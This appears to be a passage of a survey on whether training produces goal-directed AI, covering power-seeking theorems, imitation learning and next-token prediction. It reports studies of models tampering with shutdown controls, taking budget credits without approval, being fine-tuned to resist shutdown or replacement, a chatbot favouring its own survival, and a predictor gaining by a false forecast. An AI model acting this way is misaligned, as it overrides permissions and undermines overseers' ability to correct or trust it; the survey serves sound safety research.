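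Critics of Gallow reply that comparing acts two at a time can hide convergence. At the fork, switching off and entering the first room are equally likely to be the better of the two plans, but three of the four possible best plans begin with going right. Gallow's bias toward more choices covers this case. But having more choices later also makes the future less predictable, which biases the agent the other way, and Gallow told critics that he didn't know which bias would be stronger in a realistic decision.

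*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: power is useful for many goals, many agents will pursue it, and many agents will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments that power-seeking will lead to catastrophe depend on the third claim, and a theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish it.

Thorstad also objects to counting states. Suppose a developer replaces the switched-off state at the fork with "Dreamland", a network of ten harmless states, such as counting sheep or counting goats, that the robot can move among but never leave. If rewards are assigned at random, the best end state is in Dreamland ten times out of 13. If the theorem predicts behavior, developers can remove the danger by adding harmless states. But if a sensible agent would see the ten states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide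 to what agents do.

Finally, Thorstad argues that training doesn't select values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but someone who helps her doesn't do so by chance. Similarly, a system that has learned a great deal about human morality may be unlikely to end up with a random goal. Turner replies to arguments of this kind that an AI could know what people want and still not act on it. Both points are plausible, and which matters more depends on how training connects a system's knowledge to its behavior.

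Tarsney answers Gallow and earlier work by Thorstad with a version of the thesis that avoids counting states. He measures an agent's power by the set of gambles over outcomes that it can bring about. Suppose position X offers every gamble available at position Y, along with every slight variation on those gambles. At X, the agent can take its favorite gamble from Y and shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will therefore prefer X. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually produce the same outcome as if it were dead by doing nothing, and it also has other options.

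Real choices are rarely so one-sided, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for two kinds of agent.

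| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine of the ten outcomes are good | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: only one outcome is good | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent does better by ruling out an outcome, while the other does better by favoring one. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants therefore can't predict which position it would choose. Tarsney responds that near-total power is attractive to almost every agent. This makes the thesis more predictive for systems that could realistically gain such power than for those that operate among many comparably powerful rivals.

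Turner has since accepted a more basic criticism of his theorem. Another researcher argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so results about such policies don't describe intelligent behavior. Turner first replied that simplified models are a reasonable place to start, and that a capable but imperfect agent could still see that most goals are easier to reach if it stays on. He later wrote that the critic was right and that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about systems that plan with an internal utility function.

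The same critic also pointed out that the goals networks learn may look very different from a random sample of reward functions, a problem that the extension to retargetable systems doesn't solve. Gradient descent might, for instance, produce rule-following systems much more readily than systems that plan for outcomes. Before applying the theorems to a trained system, we would need to know whether training gave it a goal and, if so, what kind.

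### Derived and copied drives

A system's drive to resist shutdown may be derived, meaning the system works out that resisting serves its goal, or copied, meaning it reproduces behavior that was present in its training data. People often write about not wanting to die, and a developer could also add examples of self-preservation on purpose. Bostrom drew a similar distinction between motives that a machine inherits from a human template and those that follow from instrumental reasons, though he was thinking of detailed emulations of human brains.

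A drive derived from a goal should disappear when it no longer serves that goal. Suppose an engineer disconnects the coffee robot's off switch and the robot can detect this. A robot that plans its route to the coffee no longer has a reason to disable the switch, but one that copies the human drivers will still disable it in about 20% of runs, unless the recordings show people treating a disconnected switch differently.

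This test can mislead in both directions. People don't usually bother with switches that do nothing, so a system trained on enough recordings of both working and dead switches could copy that pattern too. Its behavior would then depend on whether a switch was useful, even though it hadn't reasoned about what the switch did.

A habit learned from rewards can also outlast its use. Once the switch is dead, the robot delivers coffee whether or not it disables the switch, so its expected reward is

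$$J = p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 1 = 1$$

for every probability $p$ of disabling it. The gradient is zero, and further training on the same reward won't remove the habit. Disabling the switch did serve the goal at one time, but it was the training process that discovered this, and the robot may not reconsider it when it acts. Stronger evidence of a derived drive would be a system that protects itself by a method that appears nowhere in its training data, and stops when protection no longer helps.

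### Testing whether usefulness matters

Experiments on language models have to rule out the simpler explanation that the model misunderstood what people wanted. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes a dispute over this explanation. In 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported high rates of sabotage when models faced shutdown during simple mathematics tasks. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording could explain much of the sabotage. A model told to finish a set of problems may treat a shutdown as an obstacle to following that instruction, even if it has no drive to survive.

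Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built a benchmark that varies how useful a shortcut is separately from how clear the rules are. It has seven office-style computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never suggests. In one task, the model has to cover a shortfall in a team's cloud-computing budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it must finish an analysis before its virtual machine shuts down, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

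Each task has eight versions. The researchers ran ten models three times on every version, for 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The table breaks these down by version.

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, approved route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Baseline with vague rules | 14 |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 |
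| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, the models took it in 8.1% of runs if it was useful and in 0.5% if it was not. This suggests that they took it to complete the task, rather than from a fixed habit of grabbing resources or resisting shutdown. But the benchmark has no version in which the shortcut is both forbidden and useless, so it doesn't directly show whether rule-breaking would also disappear when it didn't help with the task.

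The run records also suggest that the models were trying to complete their tasks. A review, carried out largely by other language models, confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first. The budget task left a shortfall of 500 credits, with no approved way to cover it. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

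The behavior varied widely between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. A small follow-up tested the Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. When the approved route was blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18.

These results are better evidence of instrumental behavior within a task than of general drives for survival or power. A model could take another team's credits to balance one budget without valuing resources in any other setting. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

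The benchmark also can't show which training method produced the behavior. Developers first train models like these to predict text, then train them with some mixture of example responses, preference judgments and rewards. A model could have copied the shortcuts from accounts of people under deadline pressure, learned them because they earned rewards, or worked them out during the task. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in their training, such as successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3.

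## Imitation learning

An imitator learns from a demonstrator who usually had a goal. A driver brakes to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but the recording contains only what she saw and did. The imitator might learn her goal, or it might learn only to brake in situations that look similar.

### Behavioral cloning and compounding errors

Behavioral cloning is the plainest form of imitation learning. To clone a driver, a developer takes three steps:

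1. Record what the driver sees at each moment and what she does with the wheel and pedals.
2. Train a network to predict her action from what she saw, by lowering the imitation loss.
3. Put the network in control. At each moment it predicts the driver's action, and the car carries out the prediction.

Training treats each moment as a separate example. Once the network is driving, each action changes its next input. A small steering error can take the car closer to the edge of the road than the driver ever went. The network has no examples of how to get back from there, so its next error may be larger.

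Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the demonstrator meets. The clone's total cost $J(\pi)$ can exceed the demonstrator's cost $J(\pi^*)$ by an amount that grows with the square of $T$:

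$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100. No run can cost more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual damage depends on whether the clone recovers. If it never recovers from its first error and every later step also goes wrong, the average number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{\,t}\big) \approx 37.$$

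If it recovers immediately each time, the average is 1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer lets the clone drive and asks the demonstrator what she would have done in each situation it reached. The developer then adds her answers to the dataset, retrains the network on all of it, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

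$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve in the situations the clones reached, and $O(1)$ is an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the demonstrator took over straight afterwards. If she could recover quickly, $u$ might be about 1, and an error rate of 0.01 over 100 steps would add about 1 to the total cost, plus the constant. If a single mistake could ruin the rest of the run, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would be quadratic in $T$ again.

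Compounding errors in behavioral cloning are evidence against goal-directed behavior, because a cloned driving policy that has left the road doesn't search for another way to its destination. DAgger teaches the policy to recover, but the demonstrator has to supply the correct actions for the situations that the policy's own actions lead to. The loss still measures only the mismatch between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's.

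### Causal confusion and self-delusion

A clone can match the recordings closely and still respond to the wrong thing. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well, but on the road it doesn't brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after someone brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better.

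The same thing happens in less artificial settings. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which one network also saw the car's recent path. It predicted held-out human actions better than a network that didn't see the path, but averaged 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, with wide variation. The recent path reveals what the driver just did, and people tend to keep doing the same thing from one moment to the next. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the clone learns to repeat the previous action. Researchers are still working on causal confusion; *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people looked to steer the network toward what mattered to them.

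de Haan and colleagues' own solution is to train a network that can act on any hypothesis about which inputs matter, and then test the hypotheses. The developer can ask the demonstrator what she would do in selected situations, or let the different versions act and see which earns the most reward. The second option brings a reward signal back into imitation learning.

Even an imitator that predicts its demonstrator perfectly can go wrong when it starts to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so in the recordings every opened box contains a prize. The imitator doesn't know where the prize is and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice as it would treat the expert's, it concludes that

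$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \text{box 1 chosen}) = 1.$$

The expert's choice was evidence because she knew where the prize was. The imitator's choice tells it nothing, and the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. To avoid it, the imitator must treat its own actions as interventions, written $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$, which don't change its beliefs about what was already true:

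$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{choose box 1})) = P(\text{prize in box 1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the imitator opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it infers that the prize is in box 2 and opens that box next. If it treats its choice as the expert's, what it has seen is impossible under its model, and the model no longer gives usable predictions. Ortega and colleagues show that, under broad conditions, an imitator that handles its own actions correctly comes to behave like the expert. It would seem to an observer to be looking for the prize, although it only works out what a better-informed expert would do.

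### Copying movements or ends

In the off-switch example, a perfect clone of the human drivers disables the switch in 20% of runs, whether or not doing so is useful, provided the training data includes both failed and successful runs. The clone copies what the drivers did and has no goal that disabling the switch could help or hinder. It also has no drives that the drivers lacked, and Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter base a safety argument on this property.

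Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to recover the demonstrator's goal. It assumes that she was roughly maximizing some reward, searches for a reward that would make her recorded behavior likely, and then trains or plans with that reward. Nobody has to write the reward down, but the finished system still maximizes a scalar reward, so the method is a boundary case between imitation learning and reinforcement learning.

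The drivers' recordings show why recovering a reward is difficult. Suppose a coffee is worth $w$ to the drivers, disabling the switch costs them $c$, and they choose somewhat randomly but favor the better option. Disabling the switch saves the coffee that would otherwise be lost with probability $q$, the chance that someone presses the switch. A common model of such choices gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = wq - c,$$

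where $p$ is the probability that they disable the switch. The recordings have $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.2$, so $w/2 - c \approx -1.39$. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The table shows how often a robot that chose in the same way would disable the switch under three of them.

| Reward that fits the recordings | Switch is dead ($q=0$) | Pressed half the time ($q=0.5$) | Always pressed ($q=1$) |
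|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is worth 0, disabling costs 1.39 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Coffee is worth 10, disabling costs 6.39 | 0.2% | 20% | 97% |
| Coffee is worth −2.77, disabling costs 0 | 50% | 20% | 6% |

With the first reward, the robot behaves like the clone. With the second, it has an instrumental drive, because it disables the switch when doing so saves coffee but almost never when the switch is dead. A robot that maximized the second reward exactly would disable the switch whenever $q$ was above 0.64 and leave it alone otherwise. Both rewards fit the recordings equally well because everyone drove past the same switch with the same chance of a press. Recordings made at several values of $q$ would narrow the choice of reward.

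Practical systems can combine both kinds of copying. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tests IMPLANT, which starts from a cloned policy and improves its actions by planning with a reward learned from the demonstrations. It did better than existing imitation methods on all the simulated control tasks, even with very few demonstrations. A version that relied on the learned reward alone did worst. A learned reward can contain the same confusions as a cloned policy. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes three robot tasks in which rewards inferred from people's preferences depended on irrelevant features, even with large amounts of data. This could be worse than the same confusion in a cloned policy, because a system that plans with such a reward will pursue the irrelevant feature.

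### Imitating a chess engine

A chess engine is a strongly goal-directed demonstrator because it searches possible continuations for one that wins. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an engine's play without the search. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion examples. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a simple program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

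The system's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was 2895 in fast online games against people. In a tournament against other programs it was 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. Ruoss and colleagues described its play against people as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because nobody has tested such networks at classical time controls.

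Nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, so the network can't simply have memorized good moves. Within the game, the network's behavior is goal-directed, because it still finds ways to win when the opponent blocks its plans. But some of this goal-directedness comes from the program around the network, which always picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a behavioral cloning version that predicts only Stockfish's preferred move. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) notes that networks that predict moves directly still play worse than systems that evaluate the result of each move.

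The examples also limited the goal the system could learn. Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate that Stockfish found as a 100% chance of winning, so the training did not favor a checkmate in two moves over a checkmate in ten.

Another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, includes a network trained to imitate a search more directly, by predicting how often the search examined each move. Miłosz and colleagues point out that this is a poor target for a network that will play without the search. How often the search examined a move is only a rough guide to whether it is the best one, and the network reaches different positions than it would with the search, just as a cloned driver reaches different situations than the driver it copies. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined one of these networks and found that habits learned in training can override its ability to look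 ahead.

To correct this, Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further, using wins, draws and losses in games against itself as rewards. About 2,000 training steps raised its accuracy on chess puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. In 71% of the puzzles it had failed before this training, the correct move was its second choice. The network had therefore learned most of its skill through imitation, and the rewards mainly changed the order of moves it already rated highly.

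### Imitating an optimizer

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested imitation of an optimizer in a much simpler setting. Their demonstrator was steepest descent, here a form of gradient descent with steps of a fixed length. The function was a bowl in four dimensions,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b),$$

with its lowest point at $b$. They recorded 20,000 runs of 4,096 steps each, and trained networks with 47 thousand to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. The training never scored how close a network came to the lowest point. They then let each network take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting positions.

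To describe the failures, they split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}, \qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is how widely the results scatter around their average. Incoherence is 0 if a system always misses in the same way, and 1 if its misses cancel out on average. In this experiment the networks always chose their most likely output, so the variance came from the different starting positions.

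Larger networks had less error, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so their incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. They also tested language models from 2025, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, and found that errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer. They suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

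Critics say the paper overstates these results, mainly because incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance. A program that always gives the same wrong answer therefore counts as perfectly coherent. Suppose one system has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, for an error (bias squared plus variance) of 10 and an incoherence of 0.1. Another has a bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, for an error of 0.1 and an incoherence of 0.9. The second system is far better at reaching the target but counts as nine times as incoherent.

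Critics also argue that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, which is different from pursuing another goal. They add that incoherence stayed the same or fell as model size increased in most comparisons between language models, while the abstract emphasizes the exceptions. Another possible explanation for the finding about longer reasoning is that a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers to a question, whichever model writes it.

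Hägele and colleagues have since revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, but they still regard the finding about longer reasoning as robust. Given the critics' objections, the experiment is weak evidence about how a far more capable AI would fail. It is better evidence about imitation, because the larger networks learned to reach a low point that their training never rewarded them for reaching.

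Even so, the networks may not represent that point as a goal. Steepest descent leads toward the lowest point from anywhere in the bowl, so a network that copies its steps will return after a push, as long as it stays in the region the recordings cover. But the network's only input is its current position, so if someone moved the lowest point, it would still head for the old one.

### Teaching self-preservation by example

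Imitation can also teach a system to argue for its own survival. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on example answers to questions about AI systems and shutdown. They compared three conditions with 1,362 examples each:

- One-shot: GPT-4.1 wrote answers following guidelines that made continued operation a central value.
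- Rewrite: GPT-4.1 revised those answers to make the reasons for continuing more explicit.
- Stripped: another model removed the first-person preferences from the rewritten answers but kept their recommendations. It could still use practical arguments, such as the disruption a shutdown would cause.

They then tested the models in 36 interactive scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout or deactivation. Another AI model talked with the trained model for up to eight turns and then scored the conversation from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 or 2 meant compliance or no protective stance, 5 to 7 meant clear attempts to delay or negotiate, and 8 to 10 meant persistent, strategic resistance.

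The rewrite condition produced the strongest self-preservation. In one scenario, the model was a help-desk assistant at a university that was moving to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep the model available during the move, and scored 8. In a separate comparison, models trained on rewrites by a larger Qwen model averaged 7.6, and models trained on rewrites by Qwen3.5-4B itself averaged 7.7. This difference means little because repeated tests of a single model varied by about 0.2.

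The models copied this drive from their training answers, which argued for continued operation by pointing to lost context and unfinished work, and they used similar arguments in new situations. The scenarios didn't vary whether staying on would help the model complete a task, so they provide no evidence that it derived the drive from another goal. In the help-desk case, the model's arguments for its survival got in the way of the task. The answers stripped of first-person reasons also favored continued operation, so the comparison can't show how much those reasons contributed.

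In another experiment in the study, de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its final answers to math questions in a box. When they tested it on other kinds of question, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. The results suggest that a system can carry a copied behavior into new situations because it has learned a general statement about itself, without working out that the behavior serves a goal.

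Fine-tuning a model to show a particular behavior can make its preferences less coherent. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models deliberately trained to have unusual or harmful traits. Most had much less coherent preferences than the original models. Among ordinary models in the same family, however, the more capable ones had more coherent preferences.

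## Self-supervised prediction

A base model is a language model trained only to predict each token from the ones before it, using an enormous amount of writing. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers. It resembles behavioral cloning, except that the text comes from millions of people with conflicting aims, and much of it doesn't record anyone's choices.

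### What the loss rewards

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, write the training objective as a sum over every token $x_t$ of every text $x$ in the collection $\mathcal{D}$. As a loss, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

During training, the network always receives the real text before the token it must predict, even if its previous prediction was wrong. It generates its own text only when someone uses it. A program then draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

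Suppose the people who steered the coffee robot kept written logs, which report that they disabled the off switch in 20% of runs. If a model gives probability $q$ to "disabled" at the point where a log reports the choice, its average loss there is

$$-\big(0.2 \ln q + 0.8 \ln (1-q)\big).$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.2$, where it equals about 0.50. A model that predicted everyone would take the surest route to coffee, and so set $q$ to 0.99, would have a loss of about 3.69. The loss therefore penalizes a model for predicting that people are better at getting coffee than they are.

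The loss doesn't favor true statements either. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, explains that a model trained on human writing has to predict what people would write even where they are likely to be wrong. The loss is also the same whether a model understands the text or uses a shortcut that makes the same predictions. Han and colleagues mention models that were told to write Python code that counts from 1 but wrote code that counts from 0, as Python normally does.

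Predicting text well can take more skill than writing it. For example, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and publish the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it. A base model's abilities are therefore not necessarily limited to those of the people who wrote its training data.

### Whether predicting is a goal

Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, denies that a predictor has a goal. In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that next-token prediction isn't a goal because "it doesn't change the world". Predicting tokens doesn't influence which ones arrive. He added that a language model gets no feedback about whether it said the right thing, because nothing in its training defines a right thing to say.

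Patel conceded that predicting tokens isn't a goal about the external world. But he pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof. This exchange doesn't settle whether base models have goals, because Patel was describing what reinforcement learning can add to a language model.

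Patel also suggested that each prediction during training is a very short episode of reinforcement learning, since the model predicts a token and then receives the correct one. The comparison fails because the model's prediction does not affect the next token.

Sutton is right about the training objective, but training on it might still produce a system with goals. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a chess network on a fixed record that its predictions couldn't influence. It still found ways to win when opponents blocked one line of play, although a small program, not the network itself, chose the move with the best prediction.

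Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains why a training task doesn't determine what kind of system it produces. Evolution selected people for reproduction, partly by giving them brains that learn by predicting what they will sense next. But someone doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction or the next sensation, and a monk with such a brain can choose celibacy.

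Alexander argues that prediction shapes a network in the same indirect way. Researchers at Anthropic studied how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training objective, which is only to predict the next token.

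The argument undercuts the claim that a predictor can't have goals, but it gives no reason to think that a predictor does have them. Human goals are also poor evidence that prediction alone would produce goals, because people learn from pleasure and pain as well as from prediction.

### Simulators and their characters

Conjecture's essay compares a base model to the laws of physics, which govern how people and rocks move without sharing anyone's aims. It calls the model a simulator, and it calls the people and things in the model's text simulacra. According to its "prediction orthogonality thesis", a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the model's own. For example, the same model can write a villain's careful plan and then the mistake that ruins it.

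The coffee logs show how a character with a goal can emerge from prediction. Suppose 20 of 100 drivers were determined to get coffee and disabled the switch in 90% of their runs, while the other 80 were cautious and disabled it in 2.5% of theirs. Together they still disabled it 20% of the time. At the start of a new log, a model has no evidence about which kind of driver is writing, so it gives disabling a 20% chance. If the log then reports that the driver disabled the switch, the probability that the driver is a determined one becomes

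$$P(\text{determined} \mid \text{disabled}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2} = 0.9.$$

The chance that this driver disables the switch on the next run is then

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.025 \approx 0.81.$$

If the first entry reports that the driver left the switch alone, the chance falls to about 5%. The same arithmetic applies when the model wrote the first entry itself, so the character it goes on to play can depend on one random draw. If the determined drivers left dead switches alone, a model playing their character would too, and it would appear to have an instrumental drive.

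*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses a game of twenty questions to show that a model hasn't settled on one character or one secret. The player asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and eventually gives up and asks for the answer. If the player has the chatbot generate that answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it never chose one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues say that a model's characters work similarly, as a range of possibilities that narrows as the conversation goes on.

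Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no goals of its own, although its characters can appear to have them. In one conversation, Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. A model has many examples of self-preservation to draw on, including people who don't want to die and science fiction computers that attack people to protect themselves. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a character with access to email or a bank account could do real harm, whether or not the underlying system cares about surviving.

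For goal-directed behavior as defined here, it makes little difference whether the goal belongs to the network or to a character. If a character finds another route when its first is blocked, the system is behaving in a goal-directed way for as long as the character lasts. But goals that depend on the text so far can disappear when the scene changes, and another prompt can produce a character with opposite goals.

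*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to AI assistants. Developers pretrain a model on text, then turn it into a useful assistant through further stages called post-training. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the model could already play, which they call the Assistant.

They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this explains and describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and any goals belong to the Assistant. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. An intermediate view allows for a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers trained a model to hold users' attention, for example, the mechanism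 could select whichever character held their attention best, even if no character had that aim.

Marks and colleagues think these questions arise mainly after post-training and note that researchers usually regard base models as predictors without agency of their own. Whether a base model can imitate an agent's behavior is a separate question from whether it could contain a hidden agent.

### Predictions that change their own targets

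Conjecture's essay argues that training gives no reason to expect a model to make text more predictable, improve its own abilities or avoid being switched off. The model never generates text during training, so nothing scores the consequences of what it writes. A model would have reasons to do these things if its goal were to predict well.

That protection depends on the data staying fixed. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes $z$ that follow when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss on one outcome. When the distribution is smooth enough, the gradient of the average loss has two parts:

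$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$ under $D(\theta)$. Ordinary training computes only the first part, and following it improves the model's predictions of the outcomes as they stand. Following the second part would change the outcomes so that they are easier to predict. This second part has the form of the policy gradient in reinforcement learning, with low loss as the reward.

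Suppose developers publish a model's forecast $\theta$ of the probability that a bank will fail. Customers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, so the true chance of failure is $0.2 + 0.5\theta$. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the developers start with a forecast of 0 and keep retraining the model on the outcomes that followed its previous forecast, the forecast moves to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and eventually settles at 0.4. There it matches the true chance of failure, and the average loss is 0.24.

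The model could get a lower loss by lying. For any forecast, the average loss works out at

$$0.2 + 0.1\theta,$$

which is lowest when $\theta = 0$. By announcing that the bank can't fail, the model would keep customers calm and make the outcome more predictable. The forecast would be false, because the bank would still fail 20% of the time, but the loss would fall to 0.2.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model like the one at 0.4 performatively stable, because retraining it on the outcomes it produces leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) contrasts this with performatively optimal models, which have the lowest loss after accounting for their influence on outcomes. The forecast of 0 is performatively optimal, but ordinary retraining doesn't reach it because the first part of the gradient is zero at 0.4 and the training never computes the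 second part.

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated retraining converges to a stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes some of the restrictive conditions in earlier guarantees. It connects stability to low regret, which means doing nearly as well over time as the best fixed predictor would have done on the same data. It concludes that ordinary learning algorithms naturally tend toward this kind of stability.

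A stable forecast can still be harmful. If customers reacted more sharply, there might be two stable forecasts, a low one after which the bank usually survives and a high one that causes the panic it predicts. Retraining could settle on the high forecast because it started nearby. That forecast would be self-fulfilling, but it wouldn't show that the model was trying to ruin the bank. If customers stopped reading the forecasts, the model wouldn't look for another way to make the bank fail.

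Selecting between models can bring back the incentive to make future data easier to predict, which the gradient leaves out. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a predictor that guessed two random numbers at each step. Both numbers averaged 0, so guessing 0 for each minimized the expected squared error at that step. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number removed all the randomness from the first number at the next step. Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected error at the current step and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next. Over many steps, this lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

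Predictors trained by gradient descent alone almost never steered their own data. Krueger and colleagues then trained many predictors side by side with the same loss and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. In large populations, the predictors often learned to steer, because those that happened to guess high made their data easier to predict, scored better and were more likely to be copied.

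Steering appeared even when selection happened after every step and so rewarded only immediate results. Krueger and colleagues suspect this is because a predictor that guesses high now probably did so on the previous step too, and is already benefiting from easier data.

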